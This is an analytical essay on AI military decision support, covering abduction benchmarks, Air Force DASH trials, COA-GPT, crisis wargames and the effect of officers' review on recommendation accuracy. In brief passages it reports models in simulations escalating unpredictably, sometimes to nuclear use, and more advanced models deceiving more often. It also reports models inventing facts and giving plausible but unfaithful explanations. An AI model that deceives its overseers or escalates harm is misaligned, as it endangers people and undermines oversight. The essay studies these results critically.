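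Models already choose between explanations somewhat as people do. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight models, including DeepSeek-R1, a set of 160 short puzzles, each offering two explanations for a pair of events. People were right 85% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters of the models got right, and 49% of the time on puzzles that at least three-quarters got wrong. Arthur argues that models which had memorised the answers would have got nearly all the puzzles right. The overlap is some evidence of real reasoning, though badly written puzzles would also mislead both people and models.

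Models are worse at producing an explanation than at choosing one. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash. On one set of everyday stories, scores averaged about 85% when the models picked an explanation from a list and 38% when they wrote one.

Another of their tests more closely resembles a headquarters, because the evidence arrived over four to six turns. The models had to name the group behind a cyber-attack from 15 to 25 pieces of evidence. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model gave the same name at every turn, although only about a fifth of the final answers were right. The model switched from a wrong name to the right one in just seven runs. A model that behaved this way at the river might decide early that the column was out of fuel, and stick to that even after scouts reported enemy radars waiting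 to track the brigade's rockets.

This weakness is serious, but it may not be permanent. None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, and in this test the researchers turned off or minimised the reasoning that models can do before answering. They also did not give the cases to people, who get stuck on first impressions too.

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, would not count even a correct answer as abduction. In their view, models produce text that looks like an explanation because they learned from human explanations, and they cannot check it against the world by themselves. But Floridi and colleagues grant that models can suggest hypotheses that people have missed. If a model suggests that the column is bait, the colonel can send a drone to look for the radars, whatever process produced the suggestion.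 They also warn that a model tends to offer an explanation when a careful person would ask for more information. In a headquarters, this tendency could do more harm than a lack of imagination.

### From proofs to battles

Mathematics has supplied the best evidence against the claim that models only extend past patterns. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a claim in geometry open since 1946. Within a week, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, researchers had adapted its core technique to disprove another major conjecture. The proof therefore contained an idea that specialists could use but had not yet applied to that conjecture. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) counted three problems on mathematicians' own lists of open questions that people had solved with AI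 that year. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859.

The third premise would lose most of its force even if both proofs merely recombined old ideas, as a sceptic might reply. A method that can settle a question that mathematicians could not answer for 167 years might also find an explanation that a tired staff has missed. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating's comments in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* support the sceptic on only one of the two proofs. He says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis used many things that people had already toyed with, but his first impression of the November proof was that it used something completely different.

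The sceptics have a stronger case when they ask whether such success carries over to war. Mathematicians can check a proof with Lean, software that rejects any step that does not follow. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in the Hindustan Times, explains that a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments because only those that pass the check count.

Suppose one in a hundred of a model's plans is good. In 500 independent attempts, the model has a 99% chance of producing at least one good plan, and a perfect checker will find it. Now suppose the checker is a combat simulation that passes every good plan but also 5% of the bad ones. About five good plans and 25 bad ones will pass, so a commander who picks one of them at random has only a one-in-six chance of getting a good plan.

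In *Alien Oracles*, an essay for War on the Rocks, Hill and Blair (2025) point to AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Wilcox and Metcalf answer that simulated wars still depend on the data behind them. They have a good point, because the rules of Go are complete, while a simulation of war has to guess how the enemy will behave. If a simulation of the river battle assumes that the enemy needs twelve hours to bring up bridging equipment, the model may find a plan that leaves the bank undefended for eleven hours, and an enemy who needs only six will be able to cross unopposed.

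Such mistakes take a long time to correct in real operations. *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of programs that learn by trial and error, lists missing information, false information such as spoofed enemy positions, and delays in learning the truth as obstacles. Officers also get little feedback, since few colonels have defended a river line and none has fought the same battle twice. Johnson claims only that experience, culture and luck give people "a sporting chance" of judging clearly. Scarce feedback is therefore a reason to doubt any claim that either officers or models judge better in novel situations.

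Some questions in war have answers that a headquarters can check in time, such as whether there are radars near the column. A model could help by suggesting where to look. But in the interactive tests in *AbductionBench*, the models' questions and actions became less relevant as an inquiry went on. For Gemini-3.8-Flash, the share that was relevant fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the harder cases lasted longer.

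The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but even with a perfect checker, someone must make sure that the statement is the right one. The Riemann hypothesis had a standard version to compare the statement with, and International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed the match. A brigade has no standard version of its problem, so a flawless plan for holding a river line could still solve the wrong problem.

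### Advice that works but nobody can explain

Hill and Blair worry about the opposite danger, that a model will be right and its commander will reject its advice. They expect advanced AI to find strategies that people would not, and the most original ones to be the hardest to understand. Asking the model to explain its plan may not help, because it might produce a plausible story that has little to do with how it reached the plan. A commander would then have to follow advice without understanding it or risk losing to an enemy who follows such advice.

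Suppose the brigade's model proposes plan D, which leaves the ford undefended. It predicts a 90% chance of holding the line with 80 casualties, and nobody on the staff can see why. With the line worth 1,000 casualties, D scores 820, against 600 for plan B. Suppose also that if the model is wrong, D has only a 20% chance of holding and results in 400 casualties, for a score of −200. D is then the better choice if the colonel is more than about 78% sure that the model is right.

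Either an explanation or a long record of success against capable opponents could give the colonel that much confidence. If D is sound, a colonel who insists on B because it makes sense takes 120 more casualties and is less likely to hold the line. This is a strong argument, and mathematicians have already accepted a similar one. Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the Riemann proof, yet James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, put his confidence in it at 98 or 99%. That confidence rests largely on the proof checker Lean, which has no equivalent in war.

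Hill and Blair propose building trust with two checks borrowed from artillery. Gunners fire only when independent calculations of the firing data agree. Similarly, a plan would gain trust when several independently developed AIs reached compatible answers. Gunners also expect their first shots to miss and use the error to correct their aim. Disagreement between the AIs would likewise be treated as a sign of error, and a person would investigate.

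The first check works against the essay's purpose, because the more original a plan is, the less likely other models are to arrive at it. Disagreement would send plan D to an officer, who by assumption cannot understand it. Having the other AIs test D for flaws is more promising, but decoys could still fool them all. The second analogy also has a gap, because a brigade cannot try out plan D and then correct it, as an observer can correct fire after seeing where a shell lands.

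Hill and Blair's historical example has similar problems. In 1863 General Ulysses S. Grant marched his army away from its supply lines to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Sherman expected disaster but obeyed, and the city fell. One reckless-looking plan that succeeded does not show how often such plans succeed. Sherman also understood the plan well enough to say what he thought was wrong with it, and, as Hill and Blair point out, he knew Grant.

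That understanding also matters in carrying out a plan. Wilcox and Metcalf think that handing too much of a staff's thinking to a model would erode the shared understanding that mission command depends on. A captain who has been told to leave the ford open, but not why, cannot tell what to do when the enemy turns up somewhere else. Plan D may therefore do worse than plan B once the radios fail, even if D is the best plan on paper.

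### What better models would leave open

Better models could settle much of this dispute. Armies could test whether a model detects traps more often than a staff does, and whether it revises its assessment as reports come in. A fair test would use situations that arose after the model was trained and live opponents who are free to deceive. If models did well, the argument from abduction would fail, whatever philosophers called the process. Johnson partly allows for this. His article covers "narrow" AI built for particular tasks, but he writes that a general AI could complete the whole decision cycle and outwit any human adversary, though it would probably give little weight to the ethical side of war.

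No test result could settle what a town or a river line is worth, or who should be accountable for the deaths. A model might accurately predict what a colonel would choose, but that would not give it the authority to choose. The moral premise is therefore more durable than the argument about novelty. It also supports a weaker conclusion, that a person must hold the authority and answer for the result but need not have thought of the plan. US Army War College Press' *Fighting with Data* (2026) accepts that AI will spread thinking across a network of people and machines, and calls for systems that preserve responsibility within it.

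An officer who answers for a plan must be able to give a reason for choosing it. A colonel who chose plan D because it appeared on a screen has no reason to give the families of the dead. If the colonel chose it because the model had beaten experienced staffs in 180 of 200 exercises, that is a reason, but it is not about the river, the ford or the soldiers sent there. People can reasonably disagree about whether it is enough, and they still would if the model had won all 200.

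## How good machine-generated plans are

The public evidence on planning models falls well short of a record that a colonel could reasonably trust, such as beating experienced staffs in 180 of 200 exercises. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) attributes the shortage of public tests of complete planning systems to secrecy. Armed forces and researchers have published smaller tests, which measure the quality of a plan in different ways.

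### Viable, correct and likely to win

A *viable* plan is one the force could carry out with the time, fuel and weapons it has. A *doctrinally correct* plan contains what the army's manuals require, in the right terms and format. A plan that is *likely to win* would probably achieve its purpose against an enemy who fights back. Some researchers instead measure how closely a plan matches what experts chose or what happened in a real battle.

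A plan can do well on one measure and badly on another. All three river plans are viable, but their chances of holding the line range from 70% to 85%, and one endangers a town. Plan D, which leaves the ford undefended, might fail an instructor's check and still hold the line nine times in ten. A correctly formatted order could send a battalion over a bridge too weak for its tanks.

| Measure | What a tester needs |
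|---|---|
| Viable | Accurate data on distances, fuel, weapons and weather, and people who know what the equipment can do |
| Doctrinally correct | The manuals and an instructor |
| Likely to win | Many battles, real or simulated, against an opponent who is free to react |
| Matches experts or history | Experts or a historical record, and a reason to think the choices were good ones |

Winning is the hardest of these to test, and most of the published results are about something else.

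### The Air Force's first two sprints

The best-known figures come from the U.S. Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week round, software teams write tools for one step of *battle management*, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Battle managers work through one scenario without the tools and later a similar one with them. The Air Force kept the companies anonymous and did not name the models in its releases.

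In the April 2025 round, crews had to decide how to respond to something that appeared in the battle. They might attack, rescue or resupply it, depending on what the rules allowed. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, the service's own release, mixed teams of people and software took a seventh of the time that people alone did. The software responded to more than twice as many problems and produced three times as many valid answers, with about the same rate of error. However, the crews always did the unaided scenario first, so practice may account for some of the gain. Having half the crews start with the software would have removed that doubt.

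The task in the DASH-2 experiment, in July 2025, was to choose a weapon for a target. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the team behind the experiments, said afterwards that software had generated ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in 16 minutes. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines made recommendations only 16 times as fast. The two officers were presumably timing different things.

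In some runs, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). Reading 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take 100 hours, so crews have to rely on the tools' ranking, which was based on the commander's intent and the changing situation.

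The Department of War says the software is as accurate as people, but does not give the human error rate. About 70% of the recommendations from one company's tool were valid, and Ohlund said that one correction to an algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude was more cautious and told reporters that some of the machine's plans were not completely viable. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a plan that uses an infrared-guided weapon when cloud would block its sensor. That mistake is harder to spot than an absurd one because the aircraft, weapon and target may all be sensible choices on a clear day.

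The software may not have been entirely to blame. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosts the rounds, says in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some wrong answers occurred because the Air Force had supplied no weather data. Battle managers would have considered the weather without being told to, but when a tool works only from the data it receives, someone has to notice what is missing.

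But the tools also offered options that crews might have overlooked. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that when something needs investigating, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft. A satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger, but his training had not prepared him to use one.

### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

DASH-3, in September 2025, tested software that generates complete courses of action, including routes, refuelling and supporting aircraft. Six companies and a military team built the tools, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official release by Henley, reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the options people produced. The software took less than a minute, while people took about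 19 minutes. The organisers saw no *hallucinations*, meaning facts that a model invents.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund listed several reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and gave the crews an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Others were more senior, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*.

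Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, from the commander's intent to tables of missiles and jammers. The organisers put the crews under pressure, and people forgot or misremembered what they had read, while the software retained all of it. However, the company behind the 97% tool had cleaned up the data before the tool used it.

An experienced crew would surely do better than 48% on a familiar airstrike, but wars also produce unfamiliar problems and tired crews. The data preparation is a more serious caveat because a headquarters may have nobody to do it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) examines how the U.S. military might use such software for ammunition supply and air planning. It reports that much of the necessary data sits with individual units, often in slides or spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself, and argues that getting the data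 is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

The test was also easier than a real operation. The software did not have to work with live weather data, because the organisers themselves announced the effects of bad weather, such as a closed airfield. Producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan in the Air Force's scheme. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

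Comparing the best tool with people in general also makes the software look better than it is. Suppose that all seven tools actually produced viable options 90% of the time, and the evaluators judged 30 options from each. The highest of the seven scores would average about 97% by luck alone. The release does not give the number of options or the other tools' scores. Luck of this kind could not account for a gap as wide as the one between the top score and 48%, but a commander who bought the winning tool might find it less reliable than its reported score.

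The 48% may also understate how useful the crews were. If a crew offers three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being viable, at least one will be viable 86% of the time (1 − 0.52³). But the commander must be able to recognise a viable plan to benefit from the extra options, because picking one at random still gives only a 48% chance of a viable plan.

The percentages measure viability and don't show how many of the plans would have worked against an enemy. In the river example, a tool that offered ten slightly different versions of plan A could score 100% even if none had more than a 70% chance of holding the line.

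### Mixed teams and the 2026 rounds

The Air Force designed DASH to test people and software together, but the releases on the 2025 rounds give no separate viability score for mixed teams. DASH-1 produced a figure for the teams' speed. DASH-2 compared mixed teams with people working alone, but the U.S. Department of War reports mainly on the machines' performance. The 97% figure from DASH-3 covers recommendations that the software generated.

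In the Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*, Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the experiments, gave her opinion that teams of people and machines would outperform either alone. Whether she is right depends on how often people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told the Air Force that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Nobody has published how much better those plans were after the crews revised them.

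In May 2026 the Air Force combined the steps from the first three rounds in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to it, and a third built courses of action around the match. Different companies' tools worked together through software from the Air Force's laboratory. In the release *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026), Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, says his team could now do five or six jobs in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, though the team had also had that week to practise.

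The release gives no viability figure for the combined tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the analysis was still under way and that early trends matched the earlier gains in speed. A viability figure would be especially useful because errors add up along a chain of tools, as they do along a chain of staff agents.

Another round followed in July 2026. Henley's official account, *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (Air Combat Command, 2026), describes it as a challenge to build tools for recommending actions and generating courses of action. A Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. The account again contains no scores. Ohlund wants later experiments to pose ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Viability will be a poor measure for those problems because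 several plans will pass, and the crew will have to decide which drawbacks to accept, as the colonel does at the river.

### Plans that look right to a staff

The Army's trials have mostly compared a model's work with a staff's. In the staff college trial, the agents scored 60% overall and 90% without the visual slides. These scores measure similarity to the students' work, and Weist and Kepley define 100% in their Small Wars Journal article as an exact match to the human product. They do not say who gave the scores.

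This scale is awkward because, read strictly, it counts any difference from the students' work against the agents, even an improvement such as the problem statement that Weist and Kepley preferred. The score also depends on how good the students' work was, and Weist and Kepley do not report an independent assessment of it. If the students had overlooked the fuel shortage in one battalion, an agent that found it would have scored further from 100%.

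The agents did worst, with 30%, in the section on terrain and the enemy, which depends on maps. A later model with drawing tools might do better. How the agents were arranged is a more lasting concern. One agent read the whole order, another covered intelligence, and a third combined their work. A fourth prepared the briefing without access to the original order, so it could not have noticed anything the others had left out.

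The saving in labour is more impressive than the percentages. Fourteen students working for five hours used 70 hours of labour, while two students working for two hours used four. Even if the pair had needed another ten hours of combined labour to add the maps and the missing risk assessments, they would have used only a fifth as much as the larger group. But the trial covered only mission analysis, so neither group produced a plan that could have been tested in battle.

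In an exercise at Fort Polk, officers of the 101st Airborne Division's 3rd Brigade created courses of action by hand and used a model to help turn them into orders. The brigade produced three orders, which took about 23 hours each. This shows how quickly a staff can work with a model's help, but not how good a machine's own ideas are. The captains who described the exercise for the Modern War Institute write that this pace significantly exceeds what most brigades manage in such exercises, but they give no figures for other brigades. They also do not report how well the brigade's plans worked once the fighting began.

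The errors the captains caught show why correct formatting is a weak measure of a plan's quality. A perfectly formatted order can contain a travel time that is wrong by an hour, making the plan impossible to carry out. The captains thought that any one of the errors could have led to friendly fire or units failing to meet. They do not say how many errors they found, so readers cannot calculate an error rate or compare it with that of an unaided staff, which also makes mistakes when tired. Their tools ran on a connected, unclassified network that no enemy was attacking.

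An academic examination comes closer to testing a model's own ideas. According to the US Army War College, a panel examined ChatGPT on allied strategy, military culture and keeping hostile powers out of the Western Hemisphere, and gave it an A-minus for strategic thinking, use of the course's concepts and communication. Google's Gemini earned the same grade that afternoon. These are reasonable criteria for senior officers, but language models are particularly good at writing clearly and applying concepts from a text, and the examination didn't test how the answers would hold up against an enemy's response.

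### COA-GPT and a score for winning

COA-GPT's first tests came closer to measuring whether a plan wins. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023, a mission, a description of the terrain, the position of every unit and short excerpts from doctrine. In some tests they used a version of GPT-4 that could also read a map image. The model had to explain why each plan was feasible in the time available, suited to the mission, worth the likely losses and distinct from the others. It then gave every unit a single command.

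The researchers tested the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game they had adapted to a military scenario. Sixteen American units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side. A plan earned 10 points for each American unit that crossed and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each American unit destroyed or sent back across a bridge. The best version of COA-GPT had an average score 3.4% lower than that of a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

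Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The expert could redirect units throughout the battle, while COA-GPT's units followed their opening commands to the end, so the model planned well to come so close. But the best version had advice from a person, in the form of two instructions that the researchers used each time. One sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other sent the scout alone to the northern bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. The second instruction already contains much of a plan. The advice raised the average score and made the results more consistent, so the 3.4% is a result for a person and a model working together.

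COA-GPT lost more units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most, but the total score doesn't show this. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the single opening command may explain COA-GPT's losses. The scoring treats one lost American unit as an even trade for one destroyed enemy unit. Suppose two plans each get 12 units across, but one destroys ten enemy units and loses eight of its own, while the other destroys six and loses four. Both score 140, though the first loses twice as many American units. Whoever wrote the scoring rule made a judgment that would normally belong to the commander. The listed points also include none for seizing the objective, which was the purpose of the mission.

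Gallitelli similarly warns armies against relying too heavily on quantitative measures in systems such as COA-GPT. A score is still useful if commanders can see what it rewards and change it. The opponent in this test is a more serious problem. The game's own program controlled the enemy, whose ground units defended fixed positions at the main crossings while one aviation unit flew a set patrol. A plan that beats such an enemy may fail against one who notices the two groups coming and moves the artillery. Goecks and Waytowich left more realistic opponents to future work.

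The Army Research Laboratory says researchers can replace the model in the version of COA-GPT that went to Fort Irwin in July 2026 without rebuilding the rest of the system. The 2024 scores are therefore a poor guide to the current version, which could run on a far stronger model than GPT-4 Turbo. The laboratory says the tool could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its account includes no results against human planners or an opponent.

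### Models and experts in battles and crises

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026) compared models with officers of several ranks on ten historical battles, with names, dates and places removed. Both groups explained causes, predicted later effects and judged resources, and the researchers compared their answers with what had happened. To check that the models were not just remembering the battles, the researchers asked them to identify each one, and the models could not identify any of the ten.

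Doumanas and colleagues conclude that carefully prompted models can offer valuable support but that handing them command would be premature. Their precaution against models answering from memory is a strength of the study. Scoring against historical outcomes is a weaker part of the design, because each battle happened only once. If Vicksburg had held out in 1863, an analyst who predicted Grant's success would have scored badly, even if Grant's plan would have worked nine times out of ten.

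Crisis games deal with decisions made before a battle, such as whether to strike first. In a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024), summarised by Doumanas and colleagues, teams of experts and teams simulated by language models played the same crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but leaned more towards pre-emptive strikes and autonomous weapons. The simulated team members also agreed with one another too easily, without arguing as people do.

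Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated countries. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 escalated less than the others. The study compared the models only with one another, so it does not show how often people would have escalated in the same positions. Another study found that five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave inconsistent answers to an identical crisis. A staff that asked such a model only once could mistake one of several possible answers for the one it would give every time.

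All of these models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but more capable models are not necessarily more restrained. Doumanas and colleagues also cite simulations of catastrophic risks in which the more advanced models escalated and deceived more often. Park and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini played opposing national leaders. The models responded to each other's moves and weighed the danger of escalation under uncertainty. This is evidence that they can play such a game competently, but Park and colleagues don't mention any human players to compare them with.

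Even a full comparison of officers' and models' choices would need a way to judge who was right. If officers wait and a model strikes, the officers may be prudent or just slow, and a war game cannot show which because its consequences are invented. Winning can also be the wrong measure in a crisis. A first strike might be viable, follow doctrine and destroy most of the enemy's launchers, yet still be a terrible choice if another day of talks would have prevented the war.

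## When an officer's review improves or worsens a recommendation

In most of the arrangements described so far, an officer checks a machine's recommendation before anyone acts on it. The officer may reject good recommendations as well as bad ones, so review raises accuracy only if it removes more errors than it adds.

### Corrections and spoiled answers

Suppose a model has to say whether vehicles in drone images are enemy tanks, and it is right with probability *a*. An officer checks every answer, corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones, and spoils a share *s* of the right ones by changing them. Then

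final accuracy = *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Here *a*(1 − *s*) covers the right answers that the officer leaves alone, and (1 − *a*)*r* covers the wrong answers that the officer puts right. An officer who corrects half of the errors (*r* = 0.5) and spoils one right answer in twenty (*s* = 0.05) has very different effects on different models:

| Model alone | After this officer's review | Ratio of *r* to *s* above which review helps |
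|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.5% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 90.5% | 9 |
| 97% | 93.7% | 32 |

In 1,000 answers, the 97% model makes 30 errors. The officer corrects 15 of them but spoils about 48 of the 970 right answers. Review helps only if *r*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), where *r* is the share of wrong answers the officer corrects, *s* is the share of right answers the officer spoils, and *a* is the model's accuracy. For this officer, the gain disappears once the model is about 91% accurate. The officer is equally good in all three cases, but a better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

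The two shares may also change as models improve. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who reported that people followed wrong advice more often when the software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose working with the 97% model makes the officer trust it more, so that *r* falls to 0.2 and *s* to 0.01. Final accuracy is then 96.6%, so the officer's review still lowers accuracy, but only by about 0.4 percentage points.

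The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in war they rarely are. If every answer is a recommendation to strike, rejecting a correct one means a tank gets away, while approving a wrong one may mean a strike on a bus. Reviewing the 97% model's recommendations prevents 15 bad strikes but loses about 48 good ones. Review is still worthwhile if a bad strike is more than about 3.2 times as bad as the loss of a good one, and most commanders would surely say it is.

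An officer can also refuse a strike without proposing an alternative, but a planner who rejects a bad route has to find a better one. Because *r* counts only the errors that end in a correct decision, an officer may be excellent at spotting bad plans and still have a low *r*.

Some decisions have no right answer to score. If the model recommends plan B at the river and the colonel chooses plan A, judging that the line is not worth eighty more casualties, that choice neither corrects an error nor introduces one. The formula applies to the estimate of 200 casualties, which could turn out wrong, but not to the choice between the plans.

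Finally, the formula compares the reviewed answers only with the model's own. An officer who would be right 85% of the time without a model does worse by reviewing a 70% model and reaching 81.5%. *Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it as something an interaction either achieves or doesn't for a particular task, set of cases and procedure. A brigade that achieves it when identifying tanks therefore can't assume that it will do so when estimating casualties.

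### Cadets, civilians and unfamiliar aircraft

Kahn and colleagues tried to measure both kinds of failure in future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each aircraft they saw was friendly or hostile, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After answering, they usually received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers supplied all the advice themselves, without using an AI model, and made it right or wrong at random. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from a nine-country survey in 2022 who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

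On the easier images, where people could check the advice by eye, Kahn and colleagues report that cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. They call this automation bias. The percentages are shares of 516 and 1,592 trials, which is roughly the number of all easy rounds with AI advice. (Each cadet had five easy rounds, about four in nine of them with AI advice, for an expected total of 524.) The advice was right in about half of those rounds, so people could have followed wrong advice only in the other half. The paper's regression uses only rounds with wrong advice and gives better estimates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians.

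The figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice. But their measure of aversion counts every trial in which the advice was right and the person did not switch. The totals show that this must include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

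The advice would have been correct in about 258 of the cadets' trials, and 229 of these count as aversion. If all 229 were rejections, the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations, on a task where they had got 77% of the practice images right.

A rough correction is possible by assuming that people's first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in practice. About 199 of the cadets' 229 cases would then be agreement, and they would have rejected right advice in about 30 of the 59 cases where they needed it, or half. The civilians got only 52% of the practice images right, so they would have needed help in about 382 cases and rejected right advice in about 304 of them, or four-fifths. On this assumption, the civilians were much more averse to the advice than the cadets, although the published percentages make the two groups look equally averse.

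The same assumption gives values for *r* and *s* if the advice is treated as the recommendation and the person's final answer as the review. The cadets would have *r* = 0.69 and *s* = 0.12, so their review would improve the recommendations of any adviser that was less than about 85% accurate. The civilians, with *r* = 0.34 and *s* = 0.38, would improve only those of an adviser that was wrong more than half the time. Practice had no time limit, so the cadets' first answers were probably less accurate in the timed rounds. If 70% of those answers were correct, the cadets' threshold would fall to about 77%. These are crude estimates from a task that takes seconds, but with either threshold, the cadets' review would make the recommendations of a 97% accurate model considerably less accurate.

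Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain why the cadets followed wrong advice less often than the civilians, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets also knew more about AI, were better at the task, and took the test three years later. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI, trust in AI, age and sex. But fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and because participants weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, the adjustments can't rule out other causes.

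The cadets did respond sensibly to evidence about their adviser. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The civilians hardly took the description into account, changing their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of cases respectively.

The civilians came from a larger study of 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024). People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% among people with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that novices are averse to AI, people who know a little are overconfident, and knowledgeable people are better calibrated.

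The advice was as likely to be right as wrong, so changing an answer was not in itself a mistake, and a low rate of changes could reflect either good calibration or obstinacy. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that it was calibration. Among people who did badly during practice, the share who used the advice correctly rose with their background in AI, from around 50% to nearly 70%. But few people had a strong background in AI, and only 25 in the whole sample answered both AI quiz questions fully correctly.

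People who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who got no practice image right changed more than 25% of their answers, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. Changing fewer answers is reasonable when skill and confidence go together, but an experienced officer who faces an unfamiliar problem may be confident without having the skill.

### Strikes that Israeli personnel would approve

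For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations of the system's recommendations reduced it.

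Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. More detailed information removed the difference. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

The experiments measured whether people would approve a strike, not whether approving it was correct. They show that participants were more reluctant to rely on the system than on people, but not that this was algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Some extra caution was justified if intelligence officers make fewer errors than the system, or if participants had no way of knowing whether they do. It was most justified where a wrong strike would have killed many civilians.

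For the same reason, the experiments can't rule out automation bias. People who approve fewer of a machine's recommendations overall may still approve the wrong ones. The University of Haifa's project web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, gives the research question as whether decision-makers defer more to AI or to human analysts, and the experiments are well designed to answer it.

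The finding that explanations reduce aversion does not establish that they improve officers' judgment. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound, and officers approve 60% of both the sound and the unsound ones. They approve 54 good strikes and six bad ones. If explanations raise both rates to 75%, officers approve 67 or 68 good strikes and seven or eight bad ones. Aversion has fallen, but the officers are no better at telling good recommendations from bad. According to the abstract, explanations also led to more thoughtful evaluation, which would be the more valuable effect. To confirm it, researchers would have to plant known errors among the recommendations and count how many the participants caught.

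Some of what influenced people's decisions had nothing to do with the system. A commenter on the Schneier on Security post reports, from the paper's tables, that people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved recommendations more often. If so, the same recommendation could be approved or rejected depending on the reviewer's feelings about the enemy.

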